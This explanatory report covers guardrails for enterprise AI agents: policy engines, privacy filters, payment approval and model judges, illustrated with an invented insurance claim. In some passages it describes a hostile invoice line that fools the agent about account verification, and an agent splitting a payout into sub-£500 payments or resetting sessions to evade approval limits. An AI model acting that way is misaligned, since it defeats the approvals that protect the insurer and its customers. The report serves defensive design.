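# Rule-based guardrails for enterprise language models: privacy filters, payment sign-off and policy registries

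## What the guardrails are and where they sit

A guardrail for a language model is a check outside the model that can allow, change, block or hold what the model reads, writes or does. Companies install guardrails when they use a model to handle customer files and payments, where a mistake can disclose a customer's illness or send money to a stranger. They usually include fixed rules on what the model may do, filters that remove personal data, a person's approval before money moves, and a list of the rules that should be in force. People who build and study these systems disagree about which guardrails to rely on most.

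Early guardrails mostly screened text. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs or outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. One of the tools it reviews, Meta's Llama Guard, sorts messages and replies into categories that the user specifies. That suits a model that only answers questions. An agent is a language model that can use software tools as well as write text, so it can also change records and request payments. It does this through tool calls, which are structured requests for another program to act, such as "pay £4,200 to account X". Because the other program carries out the payment, a guardrail can check the request before that program acts on it.

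### A claims assistant and its rules

In this invented example, a home insurer uses a claims assistant, an agent that reads files, writes letters and requests payouts. A customer, Joan Pratt, writes that a pipe burst under her kitchen and ruined the floor, and that she slipped on the wet boards and broke her wrist. She has already paid for a new floor, wants £4,200 back, and gives a new account number because she has changed banks. The assistant fetches her file, which holds her policy, the flooring firm's invoice and a hospital letter about her wrist. The model reads all of it, drafts a letter asking the flooring firm to confirm the invoice, and makes a tool call to the payment system for £4,200, which the system will pay unless something intervenes.

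The insurer has five rules:

- The assistant may pay out up to £500 automatically.
- A payout above £500 and up to £10,000 needs one approver.
- A payout above £10,000 needs two approvers.
- An account that the insurer has not paid before always needs a call-back, whatever the amount: an employee rings the customer on a number already on file and confirms the details.
- No health details go to third parties.

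An action that needs sign-off cannot go ahead until an authorised person, the approver, records a decision to allow it. The approver may also refuse. Under the maker-checker rule, whoever prepares a transaction may not also approve it, so the assistant cannot approve its own requests. The limits here cover claim payouts, but the insurer would want similar limits for every disbursement, meaning any payment out of the company, including refunds and supplier payments. Under these guardrails, Joan Pratt's £4,200 payout needs one approver and a call-back, and the letter to the flooring firm must not mention her wrist.

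Real insurers already run something close to this. In Australia, according to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, seven agents prepare small claims for spoiled food, with tasks that run from checking cover to detecting fraud, and a person makes the final payout decision. In 95% of these claims, the customer asks for 500 Australian dollars or less. The group's German pet insurance business handles many claims without a person, and processed 49.7% of them fully automatically in 2025, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

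### Where a check can sit

Joan Pratt's claim passes five points where the insurer could place a check. At several of them, the natural choice is a privacy filter, software that finds personally identifiable information (PII) in text and masks, replaces or blocks it. PII is data that identifies a person, either alone or combined with other data.

| Point | What the check inspects | What it could do with this claim |
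|---|---|---|
| Before the model | The customer's message | Swap her account number for a placeholder that only the payment system can turn back |
| On retrieved documents | Files and records on their way to the model | Hold back the hospital letter, which a claim for a floor does not need |
| On the output | The draft letter | Strike out any mention of the wrist |
| On the tool call | The tool's name, the payee and the amount | Hold the £4,200 for an approver and a call-back |
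| In the log | The record of messages, drafts, tool calls and decisions | Find a payout that left without a call-back |

Software vendors place guardrails at similar points, though the number of points varies. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists input, retrieval, execution and output "rails", plus a dialog rail that keeps a conversation of several turns on course. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open specification for controlling agents, has eight points, including the agent's start-up and the end of the session, where a policy can review the whole run for logging and audit. Microsoft's Foundry, a product for building agents, has four: user input, tool call, tool response and output. Foundry has no separate point for retrieved documents, but an agent usually fetches files through a tool, so a check on the tool response can catch them.

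The points differ in what a check can still prevent. A check on the tool call can stop a payment before the money moves. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how this works in the company's toolkit for building agents. A tool call that needs approval pauses the run, and the software saves its state. Once a person approves or rejects the call, the run resumes from where it stopped, even if that is hours later. A check in the log comes too late to stop that payment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how developers record and verify what agents do, lists its uses as debugging, audit and recovery. It can also give early warning, since an attacker who is still refining a trick may cause failed tool calls before succeeding.

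A check's position also determines what it can inspect. Suppose the insurer splits its assistant into three agents that read the file, request the payout and write the letter, in that order. In OpenAI's toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer, so both would miss the payout request. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that carries out the action. Tool calls can also go unchecked in Foundry, because a guardrail that a developer assigns to an agent fully replaces the one on the underlying model, even if the new one has no control on tool calls.

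### Instruction and enforcement

A developer could write the £500 limit into the system prompt, the text the model receives before every conversation: "Do not pay more than £500 without approval." Or the developer could put a few lines of code between the model and the payment system to read the amount and hold any payment over the limit. The rule can be the same in both places, but the model may fail to follow the prompt, while the code runs regardless of what the model writes.

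System prompts are useful but "they aren't enforceable", in Microsoft's words, because the model receives them in the same stream of text as the customer's message, the retrieved files and perhaps an attacker's text. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model has no internal division between instructions and data and only ever predicts the next token, or piece of text. A dishonest claimant could hide a line in an invoice saying that the insurer has already verified the new account, and the model might act on it. This kind of attack, in which text that should be data works as an instruction, is called prompt injection. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix it, and recommends that designers rely on safeguards that contain no language model and limit what the system can do.

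Models also break rules when no one is attacking them. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 65 office tasks in insurance, finance and other fields, each under a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. One handbook required a manager's approval for any unresolved item above $5,000, but the only approval for a $7,500 item came from the junior analyst who had incurred the expense. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found the approval message and looked up who had posted it, but mistook the analyst for the finance controller and cleared the item. In July 2026, the best model met every requirement in 36.2% of trials. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the newer ranking on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page with 52.3%. These scores exaggerate the danger to payments, because a model can fail a trial by omitting a spreadsheet column as well as by taking a forbidden action.

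*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) gives a clearer figure for broken prohibitions. It tested sixteen systems on customer-service work with simulated customers and records. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems obeyed them in 91.2% of trials, breaking them in roughly one in eleven, and completed the whole task correctly in 66.8%. Some of the tasks are deliberately adversarial, so these results are not a forecast for an insurer's ordinary claims. The best models can also do much better than the average. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace that fines agents for trading without a required approval, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 incurred no fines, while MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations.

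A model that follows a rule under one prompt may break it when the prompt is reworded. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) gave purchasing agents a rule that orders above $1,000 must go to vendors with a certain environmental certificate. When the prompt used the word "requires" and included no competing incentive, most models complied every time. When the prompt also spelled out the penalty for a breach, compliance fell substantially in every model. A line of code that compares the order with a list of certified vendors returns the same result under either wording.

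In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) describe such code, which they call a gate. The gate takes the tool's name, the details of the call and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". A rejected call never reaches the tool, and the model gets the reason so that it can try something else. They tested gates on a simulated airline whose booking tools carried out any well-formed request, including cancellations that the written policy forbade. Without gates, 78% of the failures they observed with a cheap model left the database wrong and produced no error message, so an employee reading the transcript would have thought the task had been done correctly.

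The guarantee has limits that matter for the insurer. Code on the tool call can only stop payments that pass through that tool. It must also get its facts from somewhere other than the model. If the assistant fills in a field marked "existing payee: yes" and the code relies on that entry, the call-back rule is again only an instruction to the model. The code should look the account up in the payment records itself. If the check crashes, Reddy and colleagues let the call go ahead to avoid blocking good work, whereas the Agent Control Specification provides for fail-closed handling, where a broken check stops the action. Failing closed is plainly safer for a payout of £4,200 to an unknown account.

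### Recall and precision

A guardrail that always runs can still give the wrong result. A check can compare £4,200 with £500 without error, but it can make mistakes when identifying personal data in a letter. Recall and precision measure how well it does this. Recall is the share of personal data that the check flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are personal data.

Suppose a privacy filter goes through ten items in Joan Pratt's file. Five are PII: her name, phone number, home address, date of birth and bank account number. The other five are the invoice total, the type of policy, the size of the kitchen, the make of the pipe and the shade of the new floor, "Hartley Oak". The filter flags her name, her phone number, her account number and "Hartley Oak", which looks like a surname. It has caught three of the five items it should have caught:

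recall = 3 / 5 = 60%

Of the four items it flagged, three were PII:

precision = 3 / 4 = 75%

The filter has missed the address and date of birth, and it has removed the name of the floor from the letter to the flooring firm. The insurer could make the filter flag all ten items. Recall would rise to 100%, but precision would fall to 50% and the letter would be useless. A filter that flagged only the account number would have 100% precision and 20% recall. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue that guardrails in general face this trade-off, and that reducing missed harms means blocking or damaging more good work. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, but the trade-off follows from the arithmetic whenever a filter cannot perfectly distinguish private items from harmless ones.

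Fixed rules need the same scrutiny. When Reddy and colleagues audited their airline gates, they found that one had a precision of 100% over 161 rejections and another had a precision of 5%. The second gate always ran exactly as written, but nearly all its rejections were wrong.

A company also has to know which rules it is running. A policy registry is the controlled list of rules in force, with each rule's version, owner, place of enforcement and tests. If the insurer's managers lower the automatic limit to £300 but nobody changes the code, the assistant keeps paying £500 claims without human review. This is called drift, and it happens when either the written rule or the system's behaviour changes over time without a matching change in the other.

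### Four views of what should carry the weight

Some people think a company should write its rules as code outside the model, often in a policy engine (a program that compares a requested action with written rules and returns allow, deny or hold for sign-off). Others think company policy depends too much on context for fixed code, so a model should read the policy and judge each action against it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a second model to do this. A third group would rely on a person to sign off before money moves. A fourth would drop sign-off on each payment and instead cap what the assistant can spend and monitor its actions closely.

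Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how much personal data privacy filters miss and whether someone can still recognise Joan Pratt from a letter with her name and address removed. The case for sign-off depends on whether an approver with forty payouts in the queue notices the wrong one. All four positions rest on the assumption that the running system applies the rule in the registry, which somebody has to check.

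## The case for fixed rules enforced outside the model

People who favour fixed rules assume that a model might request anything. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, makes AgentCore, a product for building and running agents. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* tells companies that "you must treat the LLM as an untrusted actor", because a model can invent a harmful action or mistake an attacker's text for an order. But a model can act only through tool calls, so a company that controls those calls can limit the damage and still let the agent plan its own work.

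A rule in code produces the same result for the same request every time. The insurer's testers can try payouts of £499, £500 and £501 and know how the live system will treat those amounts. An auditor can read the rule and search the log for payments that broke it. AWS would keep the rules in one place, outside both the agent and its tools, because checks scattered through many programs are hard to audit.

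Better models weaken the case for fixed rules less than one might expect. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tested two older OpenAI models as an airline's customer-service agent. The agent broke a rule in 52% of tasks with GPT-4o and 20% with GPT-5. Newer models probably do better. But a low average failure rate does not guarantee that certain actions cannot happen, and a company that could lose a patient database in a single run needs that guarantee.

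### How a policy engine handles a payout

When the assistant requests Joan Pratt's £4,200, the tool call goes first to a gateway, a program between the assistant and the payment system. The gateway holds the payment system's password, which the assistant lacks, so the assistant can't access the money any other way. The gateway passes the request to the policy engine.

The engine can safely take the amount from the tool call, even though the model wrote it, because the payment system will pay whatever amount the call specifies. It must use the insurer's own records to check whether the account is new and whether anyone has approved the payout. The assistant's identity should come from the platform that runs it. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) point out in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that an agent could otherwise escape the narrower rules written for it.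 They work for Redpanda, a data company that runs such a system.

With those facts, the insurer's payout rules come to a few lines of pseudocode:

```
missing = empty list
if amount > 500 and approvals < 1:       add "one approver" to missing
if amount > 10,000 and approvals < 2:    add "two approvers" to missing
if account is new and no call-back yet:  add "call-back" to missing
if missing is empty: allow the payout
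otherwise: hold it
```

Cedar is an open-source language that AWS designed for rules of this kind. In Cedar, the insurer could give the assistant permission to request payouts and then add the £500 rule:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"claims-assistant",
  action == Action::"payClaim",
  resource
);

@hold("one approver")
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"claims-assistant",
  action == Action::"payClaim",
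  resource
)
when { context.amount > 500 && context.approvals < 1 };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the action is what they want to do, and the resource is what they want to act on, here the payee's account. Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny". *OpenKedge* (2026) describes how a developer can label certain rules so that the software around Cedar sends the request to a person. Here, that label is `@hold`. If the software failed to read the label, the payout would stay refused, which is safer than letting it through without sign-off.

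The first Cedar rule permits Joan Pratt's payout because the claims assistant requested it, and the second forbids it because £4,200 is above £500 and nobody has approved it. In Cedar, a "forbid" always overrides a "permit", whatever the order of the rules, so the payout is denied. Cedar also denies any request that no rule matches. The assistant could not pay a supplier, for example, because no rule permits it.

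| Rule | Fact | Where the fact comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant may request claim payouts | The claims assistant made the request | The platform | Allow |
| Above £500, one approver | £4,200, no approval | Tool call, approval records | Hold |
| Above £10,000, two approvers | £4,200 | Tool call | Does not apply |
| New account, call-back | No earlier payment, no call | Payment records, call log | Hold |

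The payout waits until the records show both an approver and a call-back. The engine then runs the same rules again, only the "permit" rule matches, and the money goes out.

The engine also logs each decision. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, which applies rules to tool calls, records every attempted call, the decision and the outcome in a log that programs can add to but not edit. Each entry includes a code computed from the previous entry, so altering an old entry would create a detectable mismatch.

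These products are new. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the full release of its engine to 3 March 2026. Microsoft (2026) launched its toolkit a month later. The toolkit accepts rules in Cedar, Rego (the language of an older open-source engine, Open Policy Agent) or YAML, a plain text format, and can allow a call, deny it or require approval.

A company still has to check that a product can express its rules. One example rule from AWS lets an agent process refunds when `amount < 500`. If the insurer copied it, the engine would refuse a payout of exactly £500, which the insurer's own rule allows. Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* lists conditions based on a tool's name, or on whether its maker has marked it read-only or destructive, but none based on an amount. The insurer could use Google's gateway to ban a payment tool altogether,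 but would have to enforce the £500 limit somewhere else. AWS and Google let a company run new rules in a trial mode that records what they would have blocked without blocking it.

### Nine payments of £480

Suppose the call-back confirms Joan Pratt's new account, so it now counts as known. The assistant then requests nine payments of £480. Each is under £500, so the engine allows them all, and £4,320 is paid out without an approver's sign-off.

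Even without an attacker, a model might get around a rule if each refusal comes with a reason, as in Reddy and colleagues' airline gates. For example, a model that learns that payouts above £500 need approval might split the sum to finish its task. Millstone and colleagues' system avoids giving such hints by returning only a bare failure or a "pending" status, never naming the rule. This also makes it harder for the model to correct an honest mistake.

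Cedar alone does not add up the payments, because it judges each request separately and keeps no history. In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that adds up the transfers of the last five minutes, including the one requested, and refuses the transfer that brings the total to 3,000. With transfers of 1,000 each, it refuses the third. An insurer that set the limit at £500 would stop the second £480 payout, because the total would reach £960.

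Dogwood's totals cover only one session, a group of requests that share an ID supplied by the caller. AWS warns that a caller can reset a limit on the number of calls by starting a new session, and the same method would reset a limit on a total. A rule can also cover no more than 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. If the assistant opened a new session for each of Joan Pratt's emails, or paid her £480 a day for nine days, the limit would never apply.

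The insurer would do better to take the total from its own payment records and give it to the engine as one more fact. The condition in the Cedar rule would then become:

```
when { context.paidOnClaim + context.amount > 500
       && context.approvals < 1 };
```

This works in ordinary Cedar, covers any length of time, and also catches the single payout of £4,200. But if two £480 requests arrive together and the engine reads a total of £0 for both, it will allow both, so the software has to decide them one after the other. A fraudster could also spread the money across several claims, so the insurer would want a second total for each account. InfoQ (2026), reporting on Dogwood, lists trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage among the things that rules based on past events need to be meaningful.

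Cumulative limits have had less testing than limits on a single payment. As of April 2026, Microsoft's toolkit checked each call separately and could not yet detect a harmful series of permitted calls. Millstone and colleagues built cumulative rules into Redpanda's private system but left them out of their published tests.

### Giving the assistant fewer powers

The insurer can avoid some of these problems by giving the assistant only the access its job requires, a principle security engineers call least privilege. An employee with access to every claim file usually opens only the one they are working on. Millstone and colleagues warn that an agent with the same login can read all of them, and that the database will accept each read as valid.

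AgentCore applies the idea to tools. Its gateway gives the agent a list that omits any tool the rules would always refuse, so the model receives no information about those tools. Millstone and colleagues caution that a hidden tool may still work if the agent calls it, so the gateway must also refuse the call.

A company-wide rule is usually too broad for any one task. The insurer's assistant must be able to read any customer's file, because any customer may claim, but on Joan Pratt's claim it needs only hers. *Trident* (2026) addresses this by layering policies. An administrator writes an outer policy that neither the agent nor its user can change. For each task, a language model reads the user's request and writes a narrower policy within the outer one. A call that goes beyond the narrower policy needs approval, and no call can go beyond the outer one. Even if the model gets the task policy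 wrong, the assistant can do no more than the outer policy alone would have allowed.

### What tests have found

Hong and colleagues added coded checks to three benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks: an airline's service desk, a voice assistant in a car, and an assistant for medical records. Every agent had the rules in its prompt. Without the checks, agents broke rules that code could have enforced in 20% to 78% of tasks, with the highest rate on medical tasks designed to provoke violations. With the checks, the rate was zero by construction, because the checks reject exactly the calls that the researchers counted as violations.

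More usefully, the agents did not get worse at the tasks. GPT-5's success rate rose from 59% to 72% on the car tasks and from 68% to 70% on the airline tasks, though the airline difference could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with a reason stops the agent from finishing with a wrong result and helps it find a permitted way to do the task.

Millstone and colleagues tested agents on copies of two office systems, with and without their gateway, in 3,621 trials. With the gateway, failures such as protected data reaching the model or a forbidden change going through fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of tasks that the agents completed also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. However, the share of tasks done both usefully and safely rose by about 22 percentage points, which means that much of the lost work had broken a rule.

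Rules can also be so strict that they block nearly everything. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a language model to translate an 88-rule medical policy into Cedar. Hong and colleagues had used the same policy and coded 23 of its rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed the recorded runs through their larger set of rules. Among runs of ordinary tasks that had passed the hand-written checks, 86 included an attempt to write to a patient's record, and the Cedar rules would have blocked 85 of them.

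Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy, and the rules do cover more. But nobody was trying to break a rule on those tasks, and a hospital whose assistant could almost never update a record would soon switch the rules off. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. A live agent might have done both after a refusal, which a replay cannot show. Even so, the researchers report from their own field tests that overly tight rules lead developers to disable protection entirely.

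### Rules that depend on a classifier or a score

Some written rules are applied less strictly than a payment limit. NeMo Guardrails, which NVIDIA released in 2023, was an influential early toolkit for conversations. A developer wrote down typical user messages and what the system should do about each. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software turned each new message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then found the stored examples nearest to it. The written rule was fixed, but whether it applied depended on which examples were nearest. A customer who wrote "I've moved to another bank" might or might not trigger a rule about changed account details. Hong and colleagues class NeMo with guardrails that cannot give guarantees, because it also uses language models as judges.

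IBM's OneShield, which DeLuca and colleagues built, separates detecting risks from deciding how to handle them. Detectors for personal data, hateful language, health advice and other risks examine the text at the same time. Some use pattern matching and others use small trained models. The Policy Manager collects their findings and applies written rules to allow the text, mask part of it or block it. Because it has all the findings, it can apply rules that no single detector could. It might allow names and mildly rude language, but block a sentence that combines a name with any hate. The insurer could use the same method to allow health details in a letter to Joan Pratt but block them in a letter to the flooring firm. Companies can also switch between templates for different privacy laws without changing the detectors.

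IBM has run OneShield internally since late 2023, on thousands of requests a day. OneShield has also screened more than 1,200 contributions to InstructLab, an open-source project for improving language models. About 100 of these (8.25%) had problems that it flagged and people then confirmed. That figure does not measure how many problems it missed. Some detectors also raised many false alarms. On InstructLab contributions, the self-harm detector had a recall of 100% but a precision of only 30% to 38%. If the Policy Manager blocked everything that detector flagged, about two in three blocks would be wrong, even though it applied its rule correctly.

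eBay goes further and turns its rules into a score. When a buyer disputes a card payment, eBay's system writes a summary of the evidence in the seller's defence. Agaram Sundar and Morabia (2026), in *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration*, describe how it works. The system masks personal data in the evidence, and a model writes several drafts. Software scores each draft from 0 to 1 on exposed personal data, unsuitable content, the required format (schema validation) and rules specific to disputes, such as forbidden terms. Each check *j* has a weight *w* and gives the draft a score *g*, and the overall score is the weighted average:

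C = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₘgₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

If a draft reaches the chosen threshold, the system stops and uses it. A typical run makes five attempts within 20 seconds and reaches a score of 91%.

A weighted average can let a draft pass despite a serious breach. If the personal-data check carries a tenth of the total weight, a draft that prints the buyer's account number but passes every other check scores 90%, and a system with a 90% threshold would accept it. A "forbid" rule would reject the same draft. The published procedure also returns the best draft so far when time runs out, even if it scores below the threshold, although a diagram in the same paper shows such drafts going to a person. Scoring makes sense for matters of degree, such as how well a summary follows a preferred structure, but eBay would be safer using a "forbid" rule for account numbers.

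The paper also reports that eBay won 45.7% of disputes with the new summaries and 34.6% in a comparison group, a gap of 11 points. Agaram Sundar and Morabia say that they did not assign cases at random and that the groups may differ in other ways. About three-quarters of the cases with new summaries concerned fraud, against fewer than half in the comparison group, and eBay wins fraud disputes more often. With the comparison group's mix of cases, eBay would have won about 39.5% of disputes using the new summaries, which cuts the gap to about five points. Winning a dispute also does not show that a summary followed the privacy rules.

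### Objections and replies

Default denial partly answers critics who say that rules cover only what somebody foresaw. It works well for whole types of action. If nobody imagined that the claims assistant might try to pay a supplier, no rule permits the payment and the engine blocks it. Default denial is weaker against harmful uses of a permitted action, such as the nine payments of £480. There can also be a very large number of things to foresee. An automated hazard analysis of Hong and colleagues' medical assistant produced 5,138 candidate requirements, many of them presumably overlapping. The task is more manageable for an assistant with a few tools and one job. In Hong and colleagues' survey, all five benchmarks that stated general, checkable rules were for such narrow agents.

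Rules also interact in ways their authors do not expect. AWS gives the example of a shop with one rule that permits refunds below $100 for gold customers and another that forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together, the two rules block every refund to a gold customer. Cedar comes with an analysis tool that finds such conflicts by turning rules into mathematical formulas. Because the analysis covers all possible requests, not just a sample, it can catch cases that testers would miss. The tool can also compare two versions of a rule and show when the new one allows more.

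The tool cannot check whether a rule matches what the managers wanted. If someone typed £5,000 instead of £500, the tool would report a more permissive rule, and a person would have to notice the mistake. To catch such errors, *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends using test scenarios written by people who did not write the rules, and checking whether the tests catch deliberately broken versions of the rules.

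The need for trustworthy facts is harder to get around. Dogwood partly addresses it by letting a rule allow a transfer only to an account number that the company's own lookup tool returned earlier in the session, so the model cannot invent one. For many tools, a developer would first have to write a formal description of the output. Of 1,856 tools that Millstone and colleagues cite from a 2026 survey, only 234 came with one. The records may also be false. The engine could confirm that the payout matched the flooring invoice exactly even if Joan Pratt had forged the invoice.

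Finally, code cannot judge whether £4,200 is a "reasonable" price for a kitchen floor. The insurer could replace the word with a number, say £150 per square metre, but that would delay an honest claim for an expensive floor and pass an inflated claim for a cheap one. Hong and colleagues discuss a similar trade-off in an airline rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could block the compensation tool until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation", but then a customer who wrote "I want my money back" would get nothing.

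How much fixed rules help depends on the policy. Of the 126 requirements that Hong and colleagues judged relevant, code could enforce 93, or 74%, and all but five of those needed only simple checks. The share was 82% for the airline policy but 60% for the medical records policy, which a language model had written. Code could not enforce rules that concern tone, forbid making things up or need common sense, nor some rules about the order of a conversation. It can enforce payment limits and lists of approved accounts, so the case for fixed rules is strongest for payments. For requirements that code cannot express, Hong and colleagues recommend a second model as a check.

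## The case for a model that reads and applies the policy

Suppose Joan Pratt had also mentioned that the cupboard under her sink had felt damp since spring. Her policy covers sudden leaks but excludes gradual ones, unless the customer could not reasonably have noticed the leak earlier. Code can't determine from an email whether she should have looked behind the pipes. A person or a model has to understand both the policy and her account to apply the exclusion.

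Companies write most of their policies in prose, with exceptions and terms that require judgement, so people who favour model-based guardrails want a language model to interpret those policies. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) argues that fixed rules are often too rigid or too vague to take account of context.

The ban on sending health details to third parties raises the same problem. A letter to the flooring firm might ask the fitters to carry the boards inside because Mrs Pratt "can't lift anything until March". This discloses an injury without using a medical word, so a keyword filter would pass it. The same filter might block a harmless letter about a "fracture" in a pipe.

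In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) found many such false alarms in datasets that developers use to train guardrails, where many labels came from keywords. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to relabel 48,218 pieces of text in context, and its labels differed from the originals in 21% of cases. It changed 9,738 labels from "violation" to "harmless" and only 341 the other way. The researchers, who work for the guardrail developer FutureAGI, checked samples of the changes, but some of the model's new labels may also be wrong.

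A company can use a language model to apply its policy in three ways. It can put the policy in the working model's prompt, have a second model judge inputs and outputs, or have a model translate the policy into logic that another program checks.

### The policy in the working model's prompt

In the simplest design, the claims assistant receives the policy along with its other instructions. The model that handles the claim also interprets the rules, so it can ask Joan Pratt when she first noticed the damp and explain how the exclusion applies. The insurer doesn't need extra software and doesn't have to wait for a second check.

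The same design can fail in several ways, and nothing outside the model will catch the mistakes. The assistant may misread the exception, or understand it and still make the wrong tool call. If the policy is too long for the prompt, the assistant has to search for the relevant pages and may not find them.

Researchers have tested this design mostly in simulated customer service. Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, released the best-known test, tau-bench, in 2024. One language model plays a customer, and the agent under test gets a written policy and a set of tools. At the end, software compares the database with the correct result, so an agent that issues the wrong refund fails even if its reply is polite. The original version had 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *CAST* (2026).

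*τ-bench (airline, original)*, a Princeton leaderboard, reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have problems such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. Princeton also runs a cleaned version with the other 26 tasks. On that version, the most accurate agent in *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* completes 83.1% of tasks and scores 0.98 out of 1 for compliance. Another agent completes 78.5% and scores 0.99, while the agent at the bottom of the list completes 44.6% and scores 0.78. The best agents therefore fail many tasks without breaking the rules, for example by leaving a permitted change unfinished.

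In June 2025, Sierra released a successor, τ²-bench, which added a telecom company whose customers must carry out some steps themselves. In some tasks, *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains, the customer wants something the policy forbids and the agent has to refuse, while in others the agent has to make the right change. Models can now complete nearly all the telecom tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%.

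τ-Banking, a test set at a bank's customer-service desk, has proved much harder. Sierra added it in March 2026 as part of τ³-bench. The agent has to look up the policy instead of receiving it in its prompt. It searches 698 documents on accounts, cards, disputes and identity checks, and a typical task draws on about 19 of them, according to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*. Software alone scores all but one of the 97 tasks, as *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes, so the results depend very little on a judging model.

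At launch, the best model completed 25.5% of the banking tasks on the first try. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%. By the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, so its scores may not be strictly comparable with Sierra's, but progress has been fast.

Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty. When Sierra gave the launch models the relevant documents, the best score rose only to about 40%. The models still had to combine rules from several documents and act in the right order. Many also took actions the customer had not asked for. For example, an agent might correctly order a replacement card and then also file a fraud dispute. An insurer's claims manual, with exclusions in one document and exceptions in another, probably resembles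 the banking test more than the telecom one.

### Succeeding on every try

An average score hides whether an agent can repeat its successes. Tau-bench therefore also reports pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task on all of *k* separate tries. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time and its tries are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is:

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, or 66%

The chance of succeeding every time falls to about 36% over twenty tries. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which requires agents to succeed twenty times in a row and grades the records they leave behind.

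Testers can estimate pass^k without running endless series. They run each task *n* times and count *c* successes. They then calculate what share of all possible groups of *k* tries contains no failure, and average that share over the tasks:

pass^k = average of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *c*. If an agent completes a task on seven of eight tries, 35 of the 70 possible groups of four tries contain only successes. Its pass^4 for that task is therefore 50%, although its ordinary success rate is 87.5%.

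An agent's failures cluster in certain tasks. If GPT-5.5 had a 37.4% chance of completing each banking task, it would complete a given task four times in a row only about 2% of the time, but Sierra measured 20.6%. So the model must succeed fairly reliably on some tasks and almost always fail on others.

This helps an insurer, because testing can reveal repeatable failures. If the assistant always mishandles gradual leaks, the insurer can send those claims to an employee. An assistant that makes the same number of mistakes at random is harder to manage, because it may handle a claim correctly in testing and then mishandle the same kind of claim for a customer.

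### A second model as judge

The second design assigns the checking to a separate judging model. This model reads the customer's message before the assistant does, or the draft letter before it goes out, and decides whether the text complies with the policy. That is its only task, so it doesn't also have to satisfy the customer or finish the claim.

Kholkar and Ahuja, of the data-storage company Pure Storage, built judges from documents that software teams already write, namely product requirements, technical designs and the prompts in an application's code. A language model extracts each sentence that sets a security rule or limits the use of data, and sorts it into one of four groups: acceptable inputs, unacceptable inputs, acceptable outputs and unacceptable outputs. Another model checks the extraction. The system then searches the documents for examples of each rule being followed or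 broken, and builds a "policy tree" that links every rule to its source sentence and its examples.

The system turns the tree into two prompts, one for checking inputs and one for checking outputs. Each contains the rules, examples and an instruction for the model to act as a compliance analyst. The model returns a classification and a one-sentence reason, and software uses the classification to allow the text, block it or raise an alert. Security engineers review the prompts before use and can approve them, edit them or send the documents back for correction.

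For the insurer, the system should find "no health details go to third parties" in the assistant's design document and file it under unacceptable outputs. If the document includes a sample letter that mentions an illness, the judge's prompt will include that letter as an example of a violation. The judge can then compare a new letter with both the rule and the example, and may flag "can't lift anything until March" because it also reveals something about Mrs Pratt's health.

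Kholkar and Ahuja tested the system on two of their company's internal applications, one for human-resources (HR) cases and one for a security operations centre, where staff investigate possible cyberattacks. Engineers wrote lists of rules for comparison. OpenAI's o1, the best of four models at extraction, found 53% of the engineers' rules for HR and 19% for security. Only 69% of the rules it extracted for HR were correct, and only 27% for security.

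These omissions matter more than ordinary mistakes by the judge. If the extraction step misses the rule on health details, the judge will pass every letter that breaks it. A reviewer could restore the rule but would have to notice it was missing. The engineers asked for changes to both sets of prompts but deployed them after only minimal edits, which is surprising given the low extraction scores.

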